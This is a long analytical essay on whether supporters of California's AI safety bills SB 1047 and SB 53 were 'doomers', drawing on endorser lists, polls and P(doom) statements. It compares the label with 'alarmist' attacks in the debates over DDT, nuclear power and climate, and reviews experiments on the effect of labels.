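Scott Wiener never gave a P(doom), but some of the people who helped him with SB 1047 had written about their fear of extinction before he introduced the bill. A few of them fit the dictionary definition of a doomer. Most groups that endorsed his bills either wrote about other concerns, such as cyberattacks or monopolies, or published no reason for their support.

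### The extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety asked experts and public figures to sign its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and goes on to compare the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it hoped a short statement would make this easier.

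Signing the statement shows that a person, unlike Marc Andreessen, took the risk of extinction seriously enough to say so in public. It doesn't make them a doomer in the dictionary sense, because the statement gives no probability. Someone who put the risk at 1% could still think it deserved as much attention as nuclear war, which few people expect to kill everyone either.

The signers are also hard to describe as a movement. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe and Representative Ted Lieu. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too, and two of those three companies later opposed SB 1047.

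In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" as well as extinction. A person can worry about both immediate risks and extinction, so an advocate who talks about one isn't necessarily hiding a fear of the other or neglecting it.

### The sponsors and the scientists

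Hendrycks is the clearest doomer among SB 1047's backers, since he put his P(doom) above 80%. Hinton and Bengio, the scientists Wiener cited most often, are harder to classify. Hinton has said that he would personally put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 50%, but that he lowers it to between 10% and 20% to account for less worried colleagues. Bengio has given figures from about 20% to 50%. Whether either man thinks AI will "probably" destroy humanity depends on which of his figures one uses. Calling them doomers would be a slight exaggeration at most.

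The center's lobbying for the bill drew on the same fears. In April 2024, it quoted the extinction statement in its letter of support, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*. It also cited warnings from Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, that AI could cause a financial meltdown, and from METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models. METR thought developers now had to check whether new models could copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm, because it was "no longer obvious that they won't be able to". Someone could accept that reason for testing even if they expected most models to pass.

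Two months later, the center's political arm sent a milder letter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) quotes it as warning that inaction could endanger Californians and national security and could "derail" the technology's benefits. The quoted passage does not mention extinction. The committee may have cut that part, or the lobbyists may have decided that the subject would put legislators off. A lobbying letter is therefore a poor guide to what a group privately believes, and this also applies to groups whose letters never mentioned extinction.

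Nathan Calvin of the political arm told KQED that nobody had to find "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible to support the bill. He gave hackers taking down critical infrastructure as a more banal example of the danger. Calvin was trying to win over people who didn't share his colleagues' fears, but the bill's definition of critical harm supports his point.

The other two sponsors of SB 1047 gave different reasons. Encode Justice wrote about testing, cybersecurity and national security. Economic Security California Action wrote about monopoly, complaining that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models and could favor some competitors over others. The part of the bill that the group defended had no obvious connection to human extinction. In the spring of 2024, that part required cloud companies and developers of the largest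 models to publish their prices, and it banned price discrimination.

Astral Codex Ten, the pro-regulation blog, described Economic Security California Action's parent network as "a generic progressive nonprofit" that wanted a public computing cluster, and joked that the group "isn't part of our conspiracy". According to the blog, the group came to sponsor the bill because somebody had made a deal to combine the two sides' wish lists.

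The same post contains some of the best evidence for the label. Its author described SB 1047 as forcing companies to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes", and wrote of his own side that the fight had proved "AI doomers are willing to stand up to Big Tech". A reader could fairly conclude that a large part of the bill's core support came from people who feared extinction and didn't mind being called doomers. But the post relied on anonymous sources from that part of the coalition, who would have known most about their own motives.

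Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept Encode and Economic Security California Action as sponsors, but Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) quotes at length a letter in which Secure AI Project and its allies argued mainly that the bill carried out the recommendations of the working group Governor Newsom had set up after his veto. One of the working group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047.

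The letter does mention loss of control, quoting the working group's view that some risks, including this one, have "unclear but growing evidence". It presents SB 53 as a way to gather more evidence. This is almost the opposite of the confidence that "doomer" implies. Someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90% could sign the letter, but so could someone who had no estimate and wanted companies to publish enough information to form one.

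There is less evidence of what supporters of New York's RAISE Act believed. Two prominent backers, Hinton and Bengio, had the same fears. OpenAI and Micah Lasher also backed the act, but their support doesn't show what they believed about extinction.

### What the legislature's own staff wrote

Some of the gloomiest language about SB 1047 came from the legislature. After quoting the letter from AI company employees, the Assembly privacy committee's staff concluded in an official document that the bill was "a strong framework for effective oversight" of the risk of losing control of AI, which could end in extinction. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was best known for a more ordinary concern, discriminatory AI, which she wrote AB 2930 to address.

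The bill's supporters weren't predicting human extinction. They thought it "possible, but unlikely" that the model behind ChatGPT could cause a critical harm. They also thought that models large enough for the bill to cover might prove completely harmless, in which case the state should raise the threshold. They worried that an earlier draft might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since the robot's maker could have stabbed people without AI.

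The idea that AI might pose an existential risk wasn't new in Sacramento either. In 2018 the legislature adopted a resolution by Kevin Kiley, a Republican, endorsing principles that AI researchers, economists and philosophers had drawn up at a conference in Asilomar, California. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, one of the principles was to recognize that AI's risks are "potentially catastrophic or existential".

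An opponent could fairly point out that the 2018 resolution shows the movement's influence, because the Future of Life Institute had organized the conference. Legislators also often vote for symbolic resolutions without reading them closely. Still, a "doomer" idea had passed the legislature, under a Republican's name, about six years before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

### Unions, actors and other endorsers

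California committees list the organizations that support and oppose a bill, and print excerpts from some of their letters. The table below sorts the supporters' printed reasons by whether they mention extinction. It covers only seven letters, all from sponsors or groups close to the issue, because the committees printed nothing from most of the endorsers.

| Group | Bill and date | Reasons in the printed passage | Extinction |
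|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | SB 1047, April 2024 | Public safety, AI agents acting without oversight, a financial meltdown | Yes, quoting the 2023 statement |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | SB 1047, June 2024 | Safety of Californians, national security, help for academics and start-ups | No |
| Encode Justice | SB 1047, April and June 2024 | Testing, cybersecurity, national security | No |
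| Economic Security California Action | SB 1047, April 2024 | Three companies' control of computing power and large models | No |
| Future of Life Institute | SB 1047, April 2024 | Private donors' influence over the public computing cluster | No |
| The Future Society, with laboratories and start-ups | SB 1047, June 2024 | Clear standards, keeping California in the lead | No |
| Secure AI Project and allies | SB 53, September 2025 | Transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers, hacking and biological attacks | No, but it names loss of control |

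The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development and has been open about its fear of losing control of AI. But in the passage the committee chose, it warned that AI companies might give money to the state's computing cluster and gain influence over its regulators in return. The institute called this "regulatory capture", the same accusation David Sacks later made against Anthropic.

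The lists of names are better evidence of who was in each coalition. In June 2024, SB 1047 had 39 registered supporters. Six have "safe", "safety" or "alignment" in their names, and others, such as Redwood Research, do the same kind of work. Many of the rest were small technology companies and investors. Only a few groups had an obviously different purpose, including the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) in California, the Latino Community Foundation and a chapter of the progressive network Indivisible. Two privacy groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, promised support if Wiener amended the bill.

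Opponents who saw the AI safety movement in this list were therefore mostly right about affiliation. But the list doesn't show what each member believed. A start-up might sign because its founder feared extinction, or because the bill promised cheap access to a state computing cluster.

By September 2025 the coalition had changed. SB 53 had 48 supporters, of which three had "existence" or "existential" in their names and three were labor organizations (the state's AFL-CIO federation, SEIU California and the Iron Workers). Supporters also included Common Sense Media, which advises parents about technology, the Children's Advocacy Institute, the University of California, the California Democratic Party and the Little Hoover Commission, a state body that looks for waste in government.

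After the 2024 veto, Dean Ball warned the AI safety movement against "an unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten. He was responding partly to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host close to effective altruism, who had asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" behind a much broader AI bill. The unions did join the coalition, but no broader bill followed. SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 and doesn't address misinformation or jobs.

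This makes the larger coalition hard to explain with the "doomer" label. If the AI safety groups had given up their own priorities to attract unions, the law should contain something for the unions, and if the unions had come to fear extinction, their leaders would probably talk about it. The unions may simply have liked the whistleblower protections, which are useful to any organization that represents employees. The analysis doesn't include their reasons.

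The lists are also incomplete. SB 1047's June list omits the Future of Life Institute, though the institute's president was still defending the bill in July. SB 53's list of supporters omits Anthropic, the best-known company to back the bill, and its list of opponents omits the trade group Chamber of Progress, even though the analysis quotes the group's objections for two pages.

Hollywood's reasons for support are easier to identify because actors explained them in public. According to Astral Codex Ten, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom as though its real grievance was AI that copied actors' voices and took their jobs. A later open letter showed more interest in existential risk. The Verge reported that at least 11 members posted in support of SB 1047, and that the actor Sean Astin told Newsom it was "the only bill" to regulate the largest models that giant technology companies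 use. Astin's argument was about corporate power and didn't depend on any particular view of AI risk.

Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who recorded a video for the bill, was already familiar with AI risk. He is a long-time effective altruist, and his wife, Tasha McCauley, was one of the OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman. By affiliation, he fits the "doomer" label about as well as anyone in the film industry. But Ball thought most of the actors who signed up knew little about catastrophic risk and had "a more generalized dislike of technology". If he was right, "Luddite" would have described them more accurately than "doomer".

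Some writers on the left came to worry about AI by another route. Nathan Robinson, the editor of the socialist magazine Current Affairs, had dismissed most predictions about AI as hype, partly because they came from people who had also oversold cryptocurrency. He changed his mind after using the products. His list of dangers included autonomous weapons, engineered viruses, deepfake pornography and "some new catastrophic harm we haven't even considered". Most of these involve people misusing AI, and it is hard to say whether they make him a doomer.

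The position sense, in which anyone who supports the bill is a doomer, gives an odd result for SB 53. The state Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 in May 2025, with votes from Republicans including their leader, Brian Jones, so all 37 senators would count as doomers. That version was mostly about whistleblowers and the computing cluster, and the publishing requirements came later, so the vote is even weaker evidence of what the senators feared than a vote on the final text would be.

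### What the public told pollsters

Both sides commissioned polls on SB 1047, and the wording of the questions mattered a great deal. In a poll commissioned by one of the bill's sponsors, 77% of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of an encyclopedia article about the bill. The question mentioned a benefit but no drawbacks, and someone who agreed might have changed her mind if told about the lawsuits or the compliance work for developers.

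The bill's opponents commissioned a poll with the reverse problem. Astral Codex Ten parodied its question as whether people supported a "HORRIBLE BILL" that would "DEVASTATE INNOVATION" through a giant bureaucracy. The complaint is serious, because a question that describes a bill mainly by its opponents' predictions measures whether people like the predicted effects.

The two sides then agreed on neutral wording. With that wording, Californians supported the bill 62% to 25%. The blog reports majorities or strong support among Democrats, Republicans, young and old people, and tech workers. Wiener's office went further, claiming in a State Senate press release that tech workers were more likely than the general public to support the bill.

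The jointly worded poll is the most useful of the three because neither side chose the words alone. Its figure was 15 percentage points lower than the sponsor's. The wording may explain the gap, but the sponsor had asked about testing in general, and different samples can also give different results. Neither the blog nor the encyclopedia article gives a sample size for these figures, so small differences between groups of voters deserve little weight.

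The three results don't show why people supported the bill. A respondent who wanted safety tests could have been thinking of a bioweapon, a chatbot that had given her false information or a film she had seen. Using "doomer" for anyone who supports AI regulation leads to the absurd conclusion that 62% of Californians were doomers in 2024.

Ipsos found in 2024 that Americans distrusted AI companies with their personal data, but that concern has nothing to do with catastrophe. A Politico poll in September 2026 came closer to the "doomer" label, with most Americans seeing at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But people can see a moderate risk without thinking that AI will probably destroy humanity, and they had just spent days reading about Jacob Coxon's resignation, which may have influenced their answers. To connect fears with support for a particular bill, pollsters would need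 to ask the same people about both.

### Comparing belief with position

Opponents of SB 1047 could have used "doomer" to mean someone who feared extinction from AI or someone who supported the bill. One way to find out is to check whether they applied the word to people who feared extinction but opposed the bill, as we would expect under the first meaning, or to supporters who had no such fear, as we would expect under the second.

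In the table, "high" means someone signed the extinction statement or gave a P(doom) of at least 10%. The lower row combines people who dismissed the danger with people and groups who gave other reasons, because some of them never said what they thought about extinction.

| Stated risk | Supported SB 1047 | Opposed SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Dan Hendrycks (P(doom) above 80%); Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (signed the statement); Dario Amodei (signed it, and gave the final bill qualified support) | Sam Altman (signed it, but wanted federal rules); less certainly, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and James Manyika (signed it, and worked for Google, which opposed the bill) |
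| Low, or not stated | Economic Security California Action (monopoly); Samantha Gordon of TechEquity (discrimination); some SAG-AFTRA members (dismissed catastrophe, by Ball's account) | Marc Andreessen (P(doom) of zero, and his firm campaigned against the bill); Andrew Ng (thought the extinction scenario had little basis) |

Amodei fits in the first box only loosely, because his company told Newsom it was "not certain" that the amended bill's benefits outweighed its costs. Ng's view comes from Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a page criticizing the bill, where he wrote that the 2023 statement had alarmed leaders in Washington with a "dystopian science-fiction scenario".

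The most informative case is Altman, who signed a statement about extinction in 2023 and whose company opposed the best-known bill on catastrophic AI risk a year later. The company argued that AI should be left to Congress. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports Wiener's reply that California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. A person can consistently fear extinction and prefer federal law, so the company's opposition doesn't prove that Altman was insincere in 2023.

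The Google executives Hassabis, Legg and Manyika are weaker cases because they signed the statement as individuals, and any of them may have privately disagreed with Google's position.

None of the prominent attacks on SB 1047 seems to have called Altman a doomer. Conservative outlets began calling him one only in September 2026, when he agreed that AI development had to slow down. His signature had been public the whole time. He may have become more worried in the meantime, but the visible change was in the policy he supported.

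This suggests that belief alone wasn't enough to earn the label. In 2024, backing the bill alone doesn't seem to have been enough either. Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, but the main attacks focused on the Center for AI Safety and its donors. Ball distinguished the actors from people who feared catastrophe. But Kevin Frazier said that supporters were presumed to belong to a particular camp, so some people were probably less careful than Ball.

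The writers who attacked SB 1047 in 2024 mostly reserved "doomer" for people who both feared extinction and supported the bill, and for groups those people funded. This use of the word was more accurate than its targets usually admit, but it was also selective, because the same writers had no equivalent name for people who feared extinction and opposed the bill. Someone who read only the attacks could easily have assumed that only the bill's supporters feared extinction.

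Altman may have signed the statement without believing it, to make his products sound powerful. If so, he belongs in the lower row, and a signature is weaker evidence of belief for other executives too, including Amodei. This doubt applies less to Hinton, who had left Google that spring and had no AI company to promote.

### The people who thought the bills did too little

The most committed doomers don't clearly fit anywhere in the table. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose P(doom) is above 95%, declined to sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in Time that governments should stop the training of large models worldwide and indefinitely. SB 1047 was a very small step compared with that demand or the pause PauseAI wants, since it let companies train models of any size if they took precautions.

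Aaronson, the computer scientist who supported SB 1047, wrote that to a doomer like Yudkowsky, the bill might look like "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". He thought it would help most if AI's dangers arrived gradually, giving governments time to respond as they had to earlier technologies. Someone who expects a sudden takeover has less reason to care about the bill than someone who expects a series of worsening accidents.

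When a commenter asked Aaronson how a language model could be dangerous, he gave the example of faulty AI-written code in factories, dams or power stations. He expected "the kinds of small disasters that are regularly adjudicated in court". He is an imperfect example of an unworried supporter, because he had just spent two years working with safety researchers at OpenAI. But his argument holds regardless of his own P(doom).

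Aaronson did allow that the bill might have indirect effects, which could give a doomer a reason to support it. The first commenter on his post thought the law would probably be bad but should pass anyway, because humanity needed to start "practicing how to respond to the threat of AI doom". Someone who thinks this way would support a weak bill in the hope of a stronger one later.

That possibility is also the best argument Aaronson could construct for the bill's opponents. He suggested that many technology leaders saw SB 1047 as a stalking horse. In their view, the bill's contents hardly mattered, because once legislators gave people who fear catastrophe a say in policy, those people would keep asking for more until they had destroyed the industry. This view would explain why opponents cared so much about who was behind a fairly modest bill.

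Aaronson replied that the same argument would rule out any AI regulation. This doesn't quite follow, since someone could oppose bills from people who want a worldwide halt and accept similar bills from people who don't. But that person would have to know which supporters wanted the halt, and in California those supporters were in a coalition with ironworkers and a children's advocacy group.

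## "Alarmist" labels in the chemicals, nuclear and climate debates

Opponents of regulation called people hysterics, alarmists and prophets of doom decades before anyone called an AI pessimist a doomer. The arguments over pesticides, nuclear power and the climate are old enough that researchers have checked many of the warnings against what happened. Some of the people accused of alarmism were right, and some were badly wrong.

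### Pesticides

Rachel Carson was a biologist and best-selling nature writer. In Silent Spring, which the New Yorker began to excerpt in June 1962, she argued that DDT and similar insecticides were killing birds and fish, building up in the food chain and endangering people.

The chemical industry attacked Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* before it was published. Velsicol, which made the insecticide chlordane, threatened her publisher with a libel suit, and a trade association put $25,000 into a publicity campaign, according to Stoll (2012), in *Rachel Carson’s Silent Spring, a Book that Changed the World*. DuPont, Monsanto, Shell and other companies hired public relations experts to question her credibility and occasionally her sanity, according to *'Silent Spring' is Now Noisy Summer*.

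Monsanto also published "The Desolate Year", a parody of the book's opening chapter in which a world without chemical pest control starves. Thomas Jukes, a chemist at American Cyanamid, had published a similar parody in a trade magazine that August. *A Town in Harmony* (Jukes, 1962) described an idyllic town where mosquitoes carried malaria and the graveyard held children who had died of diphtheria and scarlet fever. Diphtheria and scarlet fever spread from person to person, so spraying insects wouldn't have saved the children, and Carson wasn't campaigning against vaccines or antibiotics.

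Time magazine also called Rachel Carson's case "unfair, one-sided, and hysterically overemphatic". Edwin Diamond, a Newsweek editor who had once planned to write the book with her, complained that her arguments were "more emotional than accurate", according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Deafening Criticism of Silent Spring* (2017). Some critics used an early version of the affiliation charge. William Darby, of Vanderbilt University's medical school, grouped her with organic gardeners, opponents of fluoride and "pseudo-scientists and faddists", and a former secretary of agriculture wrote privately that she was "probably a communist".

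Robert White-Stevens, the industry's spokesman, told CBS viewers in April 1963 that if people followed Carson's teachings "we would return to the Dark Ages". He was himself predicting a catastrophe, based on a ban that Carson hadn't proposed. Although The New Atlantis' *Reading Rachel Carson* criticizes her arguments as seriously flawed, it quotes her as writing that it was not her "contention that chemical pesticides must never be used". A reader's letter in Time (1962) summarized her aims as more research into nonchemical controls and into short-lived pesticides that hit only their target.

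Her main claims about wildlife held up well. President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported her in May 1963, and the Environmental Protection Agency stopped licensing DDT in 1972. It later banned or severely restricted all six of the compounds she had singled out. Researchers found that DDT thinned the eggshells of bald eagles and other birds of prey, and the birds recovered after Americans stopped spraying it.

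The evidence on human health is less clear. Time reassured its readers by citing an experiment in which 51 convicts ate 200 times the normal amount of DDT and felt no ill effects. That group was far too small to reveal an uncommon cancer. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified DDT as "probably carcinogenic", which supports Carson's suspicion but doesn't prove it.

Stoll writes that Carson's critics could never name specific errors, which is too generous to her. Time quoted her statement that adding pesticides to water anywhere threatens the purity of water everywhere, which is an exaggeration if taken literally. White-Stevens also mocked her for mourning the robin, claiming that its numbers had grown by nearly 1200% in two decades. Scientists soon refuted his use of the bird counts. Robins are still common today, but because the country gave up DDT, their survival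 can't show whether she was wrong about what more spraying would have done.

### Famine

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, made a much worse forecast. In The Population Bomb (1968) he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed many people in that decade, including in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but far fewer than he predicted. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests in Asia, and the world's death rate fell.

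Ehrlich's admirers sometimes argue that his warning helped prevent the disaster. That defense can be made for Carson, but it doesn't work for Ehrlich because he had written that the famines would come despite any crash programs.

John Maddox, the editor of Nature, attacked this kind of prophecy in The Doomsday Syndrome (1972). He thought that food production was keeping ahead of population and that pessimists underestimated people's ability to solve problems. He was right about food. But he also counted Carson among the prophets of doom, and a reader who trusted him would have been right to dismiss Ehrlich but mostly wrong to dismiss her. The reader could have told them apart only by comparing their predictions with the evidence.

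### Nuclear power

Experts were already treating the fear of radiation as a psychological problem in 1957, when a World Health Organization study group on the mental health aspects of atomic energy described much of the public's anxiety as irrational.

Some of the frightening claims deserved skepticism. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass argued that fallout from nuclear tests had killed about 400,000 American infants. Arthur Tamplin, who worked at a laboratory funded by the Atomic Energy Commission, checked the argument and thought the number was at most about 4,000. Sternglass had probably exaggerated by a factor of a hundred. Officials at the commission wanted Tamplin to publish his criticism but leave out his own estimate, which was still alarming.

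Other critics claimed instead that a reactor's cooling could fail and its core could melt. The Union of Concerned Scientists had been questioning emergency cooling systems since 1971. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That July the physicist Edward Teller appeared in a two-page newspaper advertisement under the headline "I was the only victim of Three Mile Island". He said he'd had a heart attack after working to refute the propaganda that Ralph Nader, Jane Fonda and others were spreading to scare people away from nuclear power. Dresser Industries, which had made the valve that stuck open in the accident, paid for the advertisement.

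Teller was roughly right about the health effects, though the critics had been right that a core could melt. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that the main health effect was mental stress, since the radiation doses were very small. University of Pittsburgh researchers followed more than 32,000 nearby residents until 1998 and found no consistent evidence that the radiation had raised their death rate. The epidemiologist Steve Wing reanalyzed earlier data and found more cancer downwind, but other researchers disputed his analysis.

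After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Soviet officials and doctors used "radiophobia" to explain the complaints of people living on contaminated land. A 1991 study organized by the International Atomic Energy Agency also found a lot of anxiety and no illness that it could directly attribute to radiation, though it warned that thyroid tumors might increase later. The following year, doctors in Belarus reported a sharp rise in thyroid cancer among children. Some foreign experts doubted the reports, which proved correct. By 2005 there had been more than 6,000 cases among people exposed as children or teenagers, 15 of them fatal. Contaminated milk had caused a large share of the cases, so parents in southern Belarus had good reason to worry about their families' milk in 1986.

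The highest estimates of Chernobyl's death toll have held up poorly under review. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three most affected governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the 600,000 or so people with the highest exposure. A 2009 book by Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues put the number at 985,000 by 2004. Reviewers objected that the book attributed almost any rise in mortality to radiation. The forum's projection is also uncertain, because it depends on assumptions about the effects of small doses. The forum called the effect on mental health the largest public health problem the accident had caused. Officials who talked about fear were therefore describing a real problem, but they used it to dismiss real illnesses.

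### Climate

The clearest record of people planning a campaign around the "alarmist" label comes from 1991. *Distorting the Debate* reproduces internal papers of the Information Council for the Environment (ICE), which was founded to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". Its president came from the Southern Company, an electric utility. The Edison Electric Institute, the National Coal Association and the Western Fuels Association funded ICE, according to *Information Council on the Environment (ICE)* (Bily, 2024).

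ICE planned to spend $510,000 on trials in three small markets before going national. It looked for places that got most of their electricity from coal and had a representative on one of two important House committees. Its intended audience included "older, less-educated males" and "younger, lower-income women". In newspapers, it planned to attack people who believed in global warming by comparing global warming to "historical or mythical instances of gloom and doom".

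The finished advertisements followed the plan closely. In *Doomsday is cancelled* (1991), Informed Citizens for the Environment (ICE) reminded readers that some scientists had predicted a new ice age in the 1970s. In *Who told you the earth was warming?* (1991), it asked, "Who told you the earth was warming... Chicken Little?" and referred to his "hysteria" about the sky falling. ICE also bought radio time. The trials ran in Fargo, Flagstaff and Bowling Green, and the radio material included a script for Rush Limbaugh, according to Climate Files' *1991 Information Council for the Environment Climate Denial Ad Campaign*.

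In a third advertisement, ICE asked why Minneapolis was getting colder if the earth was getting warmer. The collected papers include notes in which Greg Spoden, Minnesota's state climatologist, says that 1990 was the city's fourth-warmest year and that the record "certainly did not show cooling". The notes don't show whether ICE knew this before running the advertisement.

ICE's opinion research may explain why campaigners like to talk about their opponents' motives. People can have an opinion about motives without knowing the science. Nearly everyone in the survey rated statements about why people were publicizing global warming, while fewer had an opinion on the evidence and fewer still would judge scientists. In Chattanooga, many respondents strongly agreed that some groups were scaring the public for their own economic gain.

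Later critics of climate policy routinely used the word "alarmist". Senator James Inhofe used it in a 2003 speech suggesting that man-made global warming might be "the greatest hoax ever perpetrated on the American people". In 2006 the physicist Richard Lindzen complained in the Wall Street Journal that "alarmists" were intimidating scientists who disagreed with them.

ICE told newspaper readers that climate models couldn't accurately predict the distant future. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, compared 17 projections published since 1970 with the temperatures measured afterwards. Ten were consistent with the measurements, four had predicted too much warming, and three had predicted too little.

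A projection can be wrong because the model misrepresents the climate or because its author guessed wrongly about future emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared how much warming went with a given amount of "forcing", the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other human influences:

implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square meter, so the result is the warming that each model implied for a doubling. By this measure, 14 of the 17 models were consistent with observations. For example, NASA scientist James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 predicted too much warming, but it was consistent with observations once the researchers allowed for the difference in forcing.

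The ice age advertisement had some basis. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider warned that air pollution could cool the planet, and theirs is one of the three projections that predicted too little warming. But most of the 1970s projections that Hausfather and colleagues tested were consistent with the warming that followed, so most modelers had not forecast the ice age that ICE's advertisement referred to.

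Sea level provides a second test. In 1996 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected a rise of almost 8 centimeters over 30 years, and the sea rose about 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The close match was partly luck, because the panel underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimeters and must have overestimated something else.

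These tests cover average temperatures and sea level, not every frightening claim about the climate. "Alarmist" was the right word for the claim in a 2007 IPCC report that the Himalayan glaciers could very likely disappear by 2035. The panel admitted in 2010 that this claim was poorly supported.

### Experiments on labels

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the effect of calling someone a doomer, but psychologists have studied other unflattering names and stereotypes. In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, Wood expected the phrase "conspiracy theory" to make claims less believable. In his first experiment, 150 Americans rated the likelihood of various claims from 1 to 5. Some saw the claims labelled "ideas" and others saw them labelled "conspiracy theories". For general claims about cover-ups and abuses of power, the average rating was 2.46 in both groups.

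The participants may have already made up their minds, so for a second experiment Wood invented a scandal in Canadian politics and showed 802 people a news article about it. The headline mentioned either "corruption allegations" or "conspiracy theories". People rated how seriously they took the accusations on a 7-point scale, and the averages were 4.89 and 4.81 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting even a small effect, so the label probably has little or no effect in this setting.

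The British Psychological Society's *Labelling something a “conspiracy theory” does little to stop people from believing* describes later research that also found the label had little effect on belief. Karen Douglas, a psychologist at the University of Kent, and her colleagues proposed that people apply the label to ideas because they already find them hard to believe, according to PsyPost's *Psychology study explores how labeling an idea a conspiracy theory impacts its* (2022). If "doomer" works similarly, it would mostly appeal to people who had already dismissed AI risk.

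Stereotypes of people may have more influence. In 2013 Nadia Bashir and colleagues published a five-part study of attitudes toward feminists and environmentalists, summarized in Faunalytics' *The Ironic Impact of Activists*. The researchers repeated the environmental part with 140 Americans online, according to University of Toronto's *Haters why people shun environmentalists feminists and other activists*. Participants read a message in favor of greener behavior from a "typical" environmentalist who organized rallies, an "atypical" one who held social events to raise money, or a writer whose activism was not defined. The typical environmentalist motivated people least, according to a passage quoted in Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists*.

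Wood suggested that people may think badly of conspiracy theorists without thinking badly of the theories, which would reconcile results like these. A label could then hurt a person's reputation but not make the claim less believable. Wood didn't test this, and Bashir's team varied descriptions of activists rather than labeling them. "Doomer" is a name for a person, so if Wood is right, Josh Vlasto's remark about Alex Bores's "doomer supporters" could have made those supporters less persuasive without changing what anyone thought about the danger of AI. Both experiments measured reactions to a single article, whereas a voter may hear a label for years.

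### How AI differs

Unlike the companies that sold DDT, leading AI developers have publicly warned that their technology might kill everyone. The nearest parallel is Exxon. Its scientists projected global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, but mostly in private, while the company emphasized doubt in public.

This makes the usual explanation of industry's behavior harder to apply. Velsicol had an obvious reason to play down the dangers of chlordane. A critic who thinks AI companies are lying about extinction must propose a different motive, such as the regulatory capture that David Sacks alleges. The developers' warnings are somewhat stronger evidence than a rival's would be, though a company might also be flattered if people think its technology is dangerously capable.

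Carson had no institution behind her, whereas the AI safety movement has wealthy donors. The story of a lone scientist against a powerful industry doesn't fit a race like Bores's, in which AI money funded both sides. That people also called Carson hysterical is weak support for AI pessimists, since people said similar things about Ehrlich, whose predictions of mass famine proved wrong.

The AI forecasts are also harder to check. Carson could point to dead birds, and Hausfather and colleagues had decades of temperature records. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have no past cases from which to estimate its frequency, and nobody would be left to check the forecast if it came true. Humanity's survival to 2036 would barely count against Jacob Coxon's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within the decade, because that estimate implies a 90% chance of survival. Narrower predictions, such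 as Anthropic's 2024 forecast about serious misuse, are somewhat easier to test.
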